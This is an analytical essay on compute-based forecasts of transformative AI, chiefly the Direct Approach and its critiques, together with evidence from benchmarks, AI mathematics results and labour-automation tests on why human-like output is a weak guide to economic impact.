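Barnett and Besiroglu used the claim that indistinguishability implies competence to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. If the claim is right, the computing power needed to train a model that writes papers nobody can distinguish from a scientist's is also enough to automate science. They called their method the Direct Approach because it starts from the measured performance of language models. It was an alternative to a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the requirement from biological quantities, such as how much computation evolution needed to produce humans.

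### The procedure

The Direct Approach has five steps:

1. Choose a task that would transform society if AI could do it cheaply. Barnett and Besiroglu's main example is scientific research, represented by the writing of scientific papers.
2. Decide how much text the machine must produce before an expert can reliably identify it. This is the required k-performance.
3. Choose a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text the expert needs than an ideal judge.
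4. Use the Chinchilla scaling law to find how much computing power it takes to train a model that good.
5. Estimate when a developer will be able to afford that much computing power.

With Liu's version of the scaling law and 90 per cent confidence, steps 2 to 4 come down to two lines:

D = 1.76 × slowdown factor / length

C = (1070 / D)^6.5

D is the KL divergence per token that the model has to reach, and C is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train it. For a text of 10,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 50, D is 0.0088 and C is about 10³³, or 50 million times Liu's figure for GPT-4.

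Barnett and Besiroglu averaged estimates by Epoch AI's staff for both the length and the slowdown factor. The 15th percentile for the length was about 3,100 tokens and the 85th about 142,000. The same percentiles for the slowdown factor were about 10 and 289. According to Epoch, an average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so 142,000 tokens is about 25 papers.

The middle values, about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 53, give roughly 10³⁵ operations. But the exponent of 6.5 greatly magnifies any uncertainty in the inputs. If the two inputs vary independently, the middle 70 per cent of the resulting distribution runs from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴² operations, a range of 14 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's estimate for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own is not much more precise.

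Epoch AI described the result as a soft upper bound, since developers may find an easier route than imitation. It thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models that predict text one token at a time remain the dominant approach.

Barnett also suggested choosing the slowdown factor by looking at an existing model. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test its scaling law, used about 6 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives it a k-performance of about 75 tokens with a slowdown factor of 10, and 375 with a factor of 50. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently for the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, would choose a factor between 10 and 50. This kind of reasoning led Barnett to a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations with 2022 algorithms, and a ceiling of about 10⁴⁰. However, this method relies on one person's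 opinion of how coherent a model is, while the definition measures how soon a judge can identify the model.

### How much depends on the judge

The table shows how the requirement changes with the judge when text length is fixed at 10,000 tokens and confidence at 90 per cent.

| Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge would need | Training operations | Year reached with 12-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
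| 250 | 40 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2026 |
| 50 | 200 | 10³³ | 2030 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2034 |
| 1 (ideal judge) | 10,000 | 10⁴⁴ | 2040 |

The calculation of these years starts from 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the size that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for the largest training run of 2023. The growth rate comes from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, who told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms were cutting the amount needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. The later dates are too early because this growth can't last. Sevilla expected runs of about 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, and said that using more than 10³⁶ a year might "melt the earth" with waste heat.

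Using a judge who is ten times faster raises the estimated computing requirement about 3 million times. But the computing power AI needs to do good science can't depend on who judges its papers. Transformative AI looks close with a slowdown factor of 250 only because such a judge misses so much. An ideal judge would identify the same model after 40 tokens, or about two sentences.

Barnett and Besiroglu's definition favours a strong judge, a trained expert who may have "various tools or unlimited time". Such an expert could use a classifier trained on the model's output, and the slowdown factor might then be far below the staff's median of 53. If the factor were 10, the requirement in the table would be more than 100 times Barnett's central estimate.

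Setting the required length equal to one paper is also less demanding than it sounds. The k-performance is the average number of tokens the judge needs to become 90 per cent confident, so the judge will often identify a model with a k-performance of 10,000 tokens within a 10,000-token paper. If the evidence consists of many small clues, a judge who decides at the end of each paper will be right about 83 per cent of the time, so the model clearly fails if the standard is that the judge does no better than chance. Reducing the judge's accuracy to 55 per cent would require a KL divergence about 56 times smaller, which would take more than 200 billion times as much computing power.

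Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, from May 2024, tested how much these choices change the predicted date. The version of Epoch's model it used had a median date of 2033, with a slowdown factor between 6.6 and 433 (10th to 90th percentile). Changing that range to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and changing it to 2–5 moved the median to 2076. With the original slowdown range, making the required length ten times longer moved the median to 2057.

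### From computing power to dates

Epoch AI built a simulation to turn the requirement into dates. Each run draws a requirement at random, along with growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. For each year, the simulation multiplies the money a developer would spend on one training run by the operations a dollar buys and by the improvement in algorithms since 2023. In that run, transformative AI arrives in the first year the product exceeds the requirement.

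The original distribution for the required computing power gave some probability to amounts that developers had already used, and an early version of the forecast put the chance that transformative AI already existed at about 12 per cent. Epoch AI therefore adjusted the distribution by treating past training runs as failed attempts, which also lowered the probability of requirements only slightly above 10²⁵ operations.

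The other adjustment accounts for the method giving an upper bound. Epoch AI reduced each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ operations, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original size, so a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The size of this correction is a judgment about how much easier useful work is than imitation, and it has a large effect on the forecast dates.

In the published results, the chance of transformative AI is 57 per cent by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 91 per cent by 2100. The median arrival date is 2029, but there is a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2084 in the simulation. Epoch AI warns that these figures extrapolate past trends and are not its authors' overall view.

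The forecast also depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar replaced some of Epoch's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. This moved Epoch's median at that time from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' numbers, and to 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers. The main reason was that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by only 6 to 11 per cent a year, while Epoch assumed 34 to 91 per cent.

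The superforecasters underestimated AI spending, at least at first. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 had already cost $61 million.

They also did not believe the forecast their own numbers produced. With their inputs, the simulation gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly how likely world output was to grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. They must have disagreed with something else in the model, perhaps the computing requirement or the assumption that AI able to do science would speed up growth that much.

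### Two hundred years of world output

Liu used the same framework and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion to Epoch's. With a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4 should pass as human for about 150 words of a Turing test. A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, and the scaling law implies that a model would need about 2 billion times as much computing power to pass for that long. Liu assumes that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the new model would cost $2 × 10¹⁶, or about 200 years of world output. Even if the world spent half its output on the project and the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, paying for it would take until 2133. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, and will need something else, such as better data or a better architecture.

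Two billion times the computation used to train GPT-4 is about 4 × 10³⁴ operations, which is within Barnett's central range. The two forecasts therefore give roughly the same computing requirement, and differ mainly because Liu holds prices and algorithms fixed. Sevilla estimated that each year hardware was becoming about 35 per cent more efficient and algorithms were improving threefold. If both trends continued for ten years, the same result would cost about $17 billion.

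Liu's figure also depends heavily on the judge. Raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 50 cuts the cost from 200 years of world output to about two days' worth, without any improvement in technology.

Liu has shown that nobody will build an automated scientist by training a much larger GPT-4 using 2023 methods at 2023 prices. This is a good reason to expect methods to change, but weak evidence that an automated scientist is far away.

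### Writing a paper and doing research

Barnett's early readers objected that scientists do much more than write. Researchers also have to observe the world, and a model trained only on text can't discover the result of an experiment nobody has run. Barnett had argued that a process that reliably produces really good, non-fraudulent papers must include the research. But he accepted the objection. He said he was mainly trying to predict when language models would reason reliably over long stretches of text, and that it was questionable to assume transformative AI would follow.

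The length of a paper may also be the wrong measure. A physicist may need months of thought to find an equation that fits on one line, so a model that can write coherently for 5,600 tokens may still be unable to do the thinking behind a 5,600-token paper. Requiring a greater length would allow for this, but nobody knows how much greater it should be.

Another reader pointed out that important papers are unlike earlier ones, so a model that matches the existing literature might only repeat what scientists already know. Barnett replied that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which suggests that models trained to imitate text learn to do more than copy it. Unlike a poem, though, a scientific result has to be correct as well as new.

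Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* called the approach elegant and recommended publication, but criticised how it models the judge. A judge who knew about their own slowdown factor could correct for it and reach a verdict sooner. Sempere thought real judges also make errors, sometimes taking evidence for one source as evidence for the other.

He added that the formula doesn't suit a machine that is nearly perfect but occasionally makes an obvious blunder, such as an unnatural chess move. Suppose a model writes exactly like a scientist, except for one absurd claim in every 10,000 tokens on average. About 63 per cent of its 10,000-token papers would contain at least one such claim. This model could have the same average length before detection as one that is slightly wrong everywhere, but a laboratory that could catch the blunders would find it much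 easier to use. Sempere didn't expect this to add much error to the forecast.

### Stretching the scaling law

The forecast also requires the scaling law to hold far beyond the experiments behind it. A requirement of 10³³ operations is about 20 billion times the upper limit of DeepMind's experiments. Sempere noted that the law has several adjustable constants, and that a formula with enough of them can fit almost anything. He accepted the result as a forecast conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

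The law might not hold if there is too little text to train on. Sevilla explained that the best use of computing power requires about 20 tokens of training text for every parameter of the model. The public web has roughly 400 trillion tokens, enough at that ratio for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. A run of 10³³ operations would require almost 60 quadrillion tokens, about 140 times as many as the public web has.

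Filan asked whether this means scaling can't lead to AI as capable as people. Sevilla replied that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, since it's "much harder to write something mimicking someone than to write something useful". He advised against taking its numbers very seriously. He also expected developers to find more data, such as by training models on text that other models had written, although some studies had found that this made models worse. His own estimate of the requirement was spread roughly evenly from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ operations.

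The scaling law does not account for the quality of the text. A developer could lower the average loss by adding more shopping pages and forum posts without making the model better at science. Barnett agreed that a law measured on scientific writing would be better, but he had no data for one.

Some readers also objected to treating the floor of the scaling law as the entropy of human text, because the floor is specific to one type of model, training method and collection of text. Barnett replied that the two should coincide if the models are flexible enough, but conceded that real models may not be, partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The forecast is very sensitive to any gap between the two, because a model whose floor is just 0.01 nats per token above the true entropy can't reach a required KL divergence of 0.0088 nats per token, however large it becomes.

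The corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues, who included Barnett, published in 2024 also change the forecast. For the 10,000-token text, they lower the requirement considerably, and lower it most when the judge is good:

| Slowdown factor | Operations, original constants | Operations, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| 50 | 10³³ | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁴ |
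| 1 (ideal judge) | 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into a related version of the forecast that Epoch had published as a computer notebook. The median requirement fell from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³⁴, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The notebook's original date was 21 years later than the 2033 date from Epoch's interactive version of the same method, which apparently used different assumptions.

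*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's main practical advice, on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text, holds under various changes to the analysis. A developer can follow that advice without knowing the entropy of human writing, but the Direct Approach requires that number.

### The forecast's record

The forecast is hard to score. Its median date of 2029 is still ahead, and it gave only a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2025. An early arrival wouldn't confirm the method, because it gives an upper bound, which is compatible with any earlier date, and a late arrival would hardly refute it, because the distribution extends past 2100. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested a better test, applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go and comparing the predicted computing power with what programs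 needed to master them. In 2023 Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

Developers have changed how they train models. In 2024 Sevilla described a simple way to get more training data in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. A model attempts many problems and is then trained on its correct solutions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has since become an important part of training leading models. It can make a model much better at a task without making its text any more like a person's. The loss on human text is therefore a poorer guide to what the finished model can do than it was in 2023. The upper bound on the compute needed for imitation may still be valid, but it is less useful now that developers no longer rely on imitation alone.

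Epoch AI seems to have stopped developing the forecast. Its change log ends in March 2024, when Epoch disabled the interactive version, and the page still gives the uncorrected exponents of the scaling law. *GATE* (2025) describes a larger economic model from Epoch, which links investment in AI to computing power, computing power to the tasks that AI can automate, and automation to economic growth and further investment. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that in this model, investment in computing could exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Epoch cautions that the model is better for studying general patterns than for making precise predictions.

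The AI Futures Project, a research group that updates its estimates several times a year, publishes some of the most detailed current forecasts. It calculates when developers will have enough computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, as Epoch did. But it bases the requirement on what AI can do and how much it speeds up work, rather than on whether a judge can tell AI output from human output.

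One of AI Futures Project's milestones is the "automated coder", which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group originally set the requirement for this milestone using time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. Like k-performance, it grows as models improve, but a model extends it by completing harder tasks rather than by going undetected for longer.

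Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, a problem much like Epoch's difficulty in choosing a length. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. They subtracted 1 from the uplift and estimated how long the result takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5. After one doubling they would work twice as fast, and after two doublings three times as fast.

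By November, the group had sharply shortened its forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent.

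They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, Epoch's median of 2029 will have been close, but this would do little to support the Direct Approach, because their forecasts don't depend on how well AI imitates people.

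The group reached its dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is limited support for the forecast, because much of the evidence comes from a single company and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also warn that the self-reports may be too optimistic. Engineers who estimate how much AI helps them are also acting as judges, and they rarely see how long the same work would have taken without it.

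## Why human-like output is a weak guide to economic and scientific effect

Even if passing the test shows competence, forecasts such as the Direct Approach also depend on the claim that a competent system could transform society. A machine can pass a strict test and change very little, and AI has changed mathematics a great deal without anyone mistaking its proofs for human work.

### A model that makes almost no discoveries

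Suppose one human scientific paper in 1,000 contains a major discovery (the numbers here are invented). Suppose also that a model's papers match human ones in every other way, but only one in a million contains a major discovery.

The total variation distance between the two sources is 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999. The accuracy formula for the ideal judge implies that a judge who reads a single paper can be right at most about 50.05 per cent of the time, so the AI would pass in almost any experiment.

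The loss in value depends on how much a discovery is worth. If a major discovery is worth as much as 100,000 ordinary papers, 1,000 human papers are worth about 101,000 ordinary ones, while 1,000 of the model's are worth about 1,100, nearly 99 per cent less. The guarantee that comes with passing the test still holds, because replacing one human paper with one of the model's changes the chance of a discovery by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the guarantee limits only changes in probability, and here most of the value comes from a very unlikely outcome.

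A judge who read many papers from the same source could do better, but would need to read about 2,200 without finding a major discovery to be 90 per cent sure that the model wrote them. The judge would also have to recognise a discovery on reading it, and scientists sometimes take years to see that a result matters.

The problem would not show up in the model's training loss either. If a paper has 5,600 tokens, the missing discoveries add about 0.000001 nats per token to the KL divergence, less than 1/8,000 of the 0.0088 nats that the Direct Approach allows for a 10,000-token text and a slowdown factor of 50.

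Writing more papers might make up for the shortage. A cheap model could write a million papers for every thousand by people, and each set would contain one major discovery on average. But finding the model's discovery by reading all million papers, at an hour each, would take one person about 500 working years. The extra papers would help much more in a field where a computer can check the results.

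### Being right every time

Reliability is also hard to judge from a single answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models were right once and how often they were right every time. Its 544 simple questions come in 136 sets of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

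The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a set correctly, four times each. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and others fell much further:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
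| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5 only 23 per cent. They did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from answers that changed between tries. A company can learn not to use a model for the first kind of question, but intermittent mistakes are harder to plan around.

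People answered the original question in each set correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. They did not answer the variants, so the exam can't show whether people are more consistent than the models. Both scores also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. At least one model had got each question wrong, and at most one of four people had.

The models and the people made different kinds of mistakes. On the candidate questions, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on arithmetic and rule-following, while the reverse was true of the models. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects, made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. A firm that replaces clerks with a model may therefore find that checks designed to catch the clerks' errors miss the model's.

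Small error rates matter most in long processes. If an insurance claim goes through 50 automated steps that are each right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, only 36 per cent of claims will get through without a mistake. The insurer then needs people to check the results, which may use up much of the saving from automation.

### Institutions and demand

Reliable work can still have little effect if nothing else changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

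Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test. If AI found it in an afternoon, patients would still wait eight years, so the whole process would be only one and a half times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether testing could be sped up, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

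They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Even the strictest test of driving skill would not have predicted it.

Their opponents expect superintelligent AI to remove such obstacles. A very capable system might design shorter trials, or predict a drug's side effects so well that regulators asked for less evidence. Regulators would still have to decide to trust it, and nobody can tell from the system's output how long that would take.

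Software security provides some evidence that discoveries can increase without a matching increase in their effects. METR's *Q* (2026), an analysis of how much AI has accelerated discovery, reports a rise in newly disclosed software vulnerabilities, many of them credited to AI in projects such as cURL and OpenSSL. Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or most of the new flaws may have been of little use to attackers. In either case, a count of discoveries would overstate the change in attacks.

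Demand also limits the economic effect of human-like output. If nobody could tell a machine's songs from a band's, a streaming service could offer millions more songs, but its customers would have no more time to listen. And many listeners care who made a song, and might turn it off if it were labeled as machine-made.

### Mathematics that nobody mistook for human work

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is a machine and find it useful anyway. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it.

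Mathematics is the clearest case of AI having a large scientific effect without passing as human. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The result was openly credited to AI, and checking it took less than a day (Fortune, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and reports that people and AI systems had resolved dozens of open problems in a few months, with AI doing all or much of the work.

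The October release, described in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), is the best documented. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. It classed 63 per cent of these as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model mostly proved or disproved general statements by argument rather than searching for a single exception.

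Mathematicians needed to know whether the proofs were right, not who had written them. For 42 per cent of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The rest also needed checking. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal in advanced mathematics.

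The mathematicians also gave the work credit even though it came from a machine. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that two of the solutions used a favourite technique of his on problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Tim Santens had thought of the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction".

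An indistinguishability test would have been irrelevant, and the release as a whole would surely have failed one, because no mathematician could publish on 372 problems in so many fields on a single day.

This is strong evidence that AI can have a large scientific effect while its output remains recognisable as AI-made, but weaker evidence about its economic effect. According to Leech and colleagues, the result on the zeta function has no practical use. It removes the need for chance in some algorithms, but the randomised versions were already fast. METR thinks AI has probably accelerated discovery in mathematics, but finds the value of the extra work hard to measure.

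Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. In the group's first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers by leading AI agents for poor quality, so it hardly mattered whether the reviewers could tell that AI had written them.

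### Cost, speed and copies

If two systems write identical legal memos, no one judging the memos can tell the systems apart, even if one takes a minute and costs $2 per memo and the other takes a week and costs $5,000. The expensive system might not replace any lawyers, while a company could use the cheap one to review every contract it had ever signed, which it would never have paid lawyers to do.

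The mathematical results show how much cost can matter. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in the October release took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The estimate doesn't cover the zeta function paper, which OpenAI produced by a different procedure. If unsuccessful attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about 11 times as much, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still a small part of a mathematician's annual salary. Two months before the October release, OpenAI had put the total cost of finding new results on ten open problems at about $2,000, in a statement that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

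Developers can also run many copies of a model as soon as one exists, whereas training a second lawyer takes as long as training the first. But copies tend to share their mistakes. If 10,000 lawyers review 10,000 contracts, they will overlook different things, but 10,000 copies of a model may all overlook the same unusual clause. Even different models can make the same mistake. In one set of spatial questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they made few mistakes on the other three.

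A judge who reads one memo from a person and one from an AI system has no evidence about what each cost to produce or whether copies of the system make the same mistakes. A forecaster needs to see the bill to learn the cost, and has to look at many copies working on the same problem to learn about shared mistakes.

### Asking whether the work is good

Researchers measuring AI's economic value now often ask judges to rate the quality of a piece of work, not to guess whether a person or an AI made it. Two of the best-known tests of this kind have produced very different results.

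OpenAI's GDPval (Arora, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Each task requires a piece of work such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experts from the occupation compare a model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and product design. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a paying client would accept it. Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement between evaluators.

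| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | A client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score by another model | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The GDPval scores come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, and the others from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both sets of scores are for models that their developers have since replaced. OpenAI published no GDPval score for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

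The same model matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed almost all of the freelance projects. One reason is that GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, which language models are good at producing, while many of the freelance projects require a model to operate software for 3D design, video or sound.

Scores also depend on whether the work is compared with a human's or has to be accepted as a whole. When an AI's report is compared with a human's, a clearer argument can outweigh a weak chart, and the human report may have weaknesses too. A client is more likely to reject a whole advertisement over one flaw, such as a voice that doesn't match the pictures. Suppose a project has 17 parts, the AI has an independent 85 per cent chance of doing each part well, and the client accepts only projects with no bad part. The client will then accept about 6 per cent of projects. Real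 projects won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows how an AI can score high on short tasks and low on whole projects.

Ties also raise scores on GDPval. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60 per cent if 20 per cent of comparisons were ties. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent, so unless at least about 70 per cent of its comparisons were ties, the expert graders preferred its work to the professionals' more often than the reverse. They would then have been responding to a difference, as were the interrogators who preferred GPT-4.5 to real people, and GPT-5.5 would fail a strict test of indistinguishability because its work was better.

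A score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure the share of freelance work that AI will take over, because cost also matters. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average price of a professional. The client would also have had to inspect about six pieces of work to find a good one. Cheaper models or higher success rates would quickly change this calculation. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent to about 16 per cent between October 2025 and July 2026.

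The results of these tests also depend on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The AI judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Only a judge who opened the 3D model would have noticed. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help researchers follow progress, but it can't measure how much work AI can do.

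The Center for AI Safety also found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. A professional may quickly transcribe a piece of music that a model can't transcribe at all, while a model can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. This is a problem for any forecast that uses length as a measure of difficulty, including one based on how many tokens a model can write before a judge identifies it.

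Even a perfect score on either test would leave part of a job untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and respond when a planning office changes its decision.

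Broader evidence suggests that AI is improving gradually across many kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If this pattern continues, there may be no particular moment when AI output becomes good enough and large effects begin.

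### Whether to compare AI with people at all

Some researchers would give up replacement as the goal. The *Science* article that CHIA summarises, by Jose Hernandez-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues, proposes evaluating AI from three standpoints. "Diversity" concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. "Partnership" concerns whether people who work with it become more capable or lose skills, and "systemicity" concerns whether its use benefits society as a whole.

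Students might be unable to tell an AI maths tutor's explanations from a teacher's, and still be worse at algebra after a year because the AI gave them the answers too readily. Lesson transcripts might not reveal this, but an exam taken without the tutor would.

These views are more useful for deciding how to use AI than for forecasting when it will transform the economy, because a system can have enormous effects without working well with people.

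### The remote worker nobody notices

The last step of the chain is most convincing when the test is much longer. Some people hold that AI would be transformative if it could replace a remote worker for, say, a year, answering messages, joining video calls and finishing projects without its manager or colleagues suspecting anything.

This test avoids many of the weaknesses of shorter ones. The judges see months of work and have to live with its mistakes, and the tasks are the ones the employer pays for. The employer also doesn't need to reorganise the company to use the system, which partly answers Kapoor and colleagues, who expect reorganisation, among other things, to be slow.

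Replacing one worker changes little, so the argument depends on copying. If the system were cheap, companies could employ millions of copies within months. The effect would depend on what work the copies did. Suppose 30 per cent of all work could be done remotely, machines took it over at almost no cost, and the people who had done it moved to the remaining work. If the economy still needed every kind of work in the same proportions, output would rise to at most 1/0.7 times its earlier level, a gain of about 43 per cent. That would be an extraordinary one-time gain, but far smaller than that of the industrial revolution.

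The effect could be much larger if the remote workers included researchers, whose discoveries would make all other work more productive year after year. But the year-long test is weakest for researchers, because a manager could employ a scientist for a year without expecting a major discovery. A model that makes almost no major discoveries would therefore still pass.

Testing whether a machine can work unnoticed in a human's job also misses some obstacles to using it openly. If a hospital's remote radiologist is secretly a machine, every report has a licensed doctor's name on it. Once the hospital finds out, it has to find someone else to sign the reports and an insurer who will cover them. Other employers would face fewer difficulties. A software company that can run and test a system's code may be happy to use it even if everyone knows it is a machine, and would have no reason to wait for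 one that could pass as a colleague.
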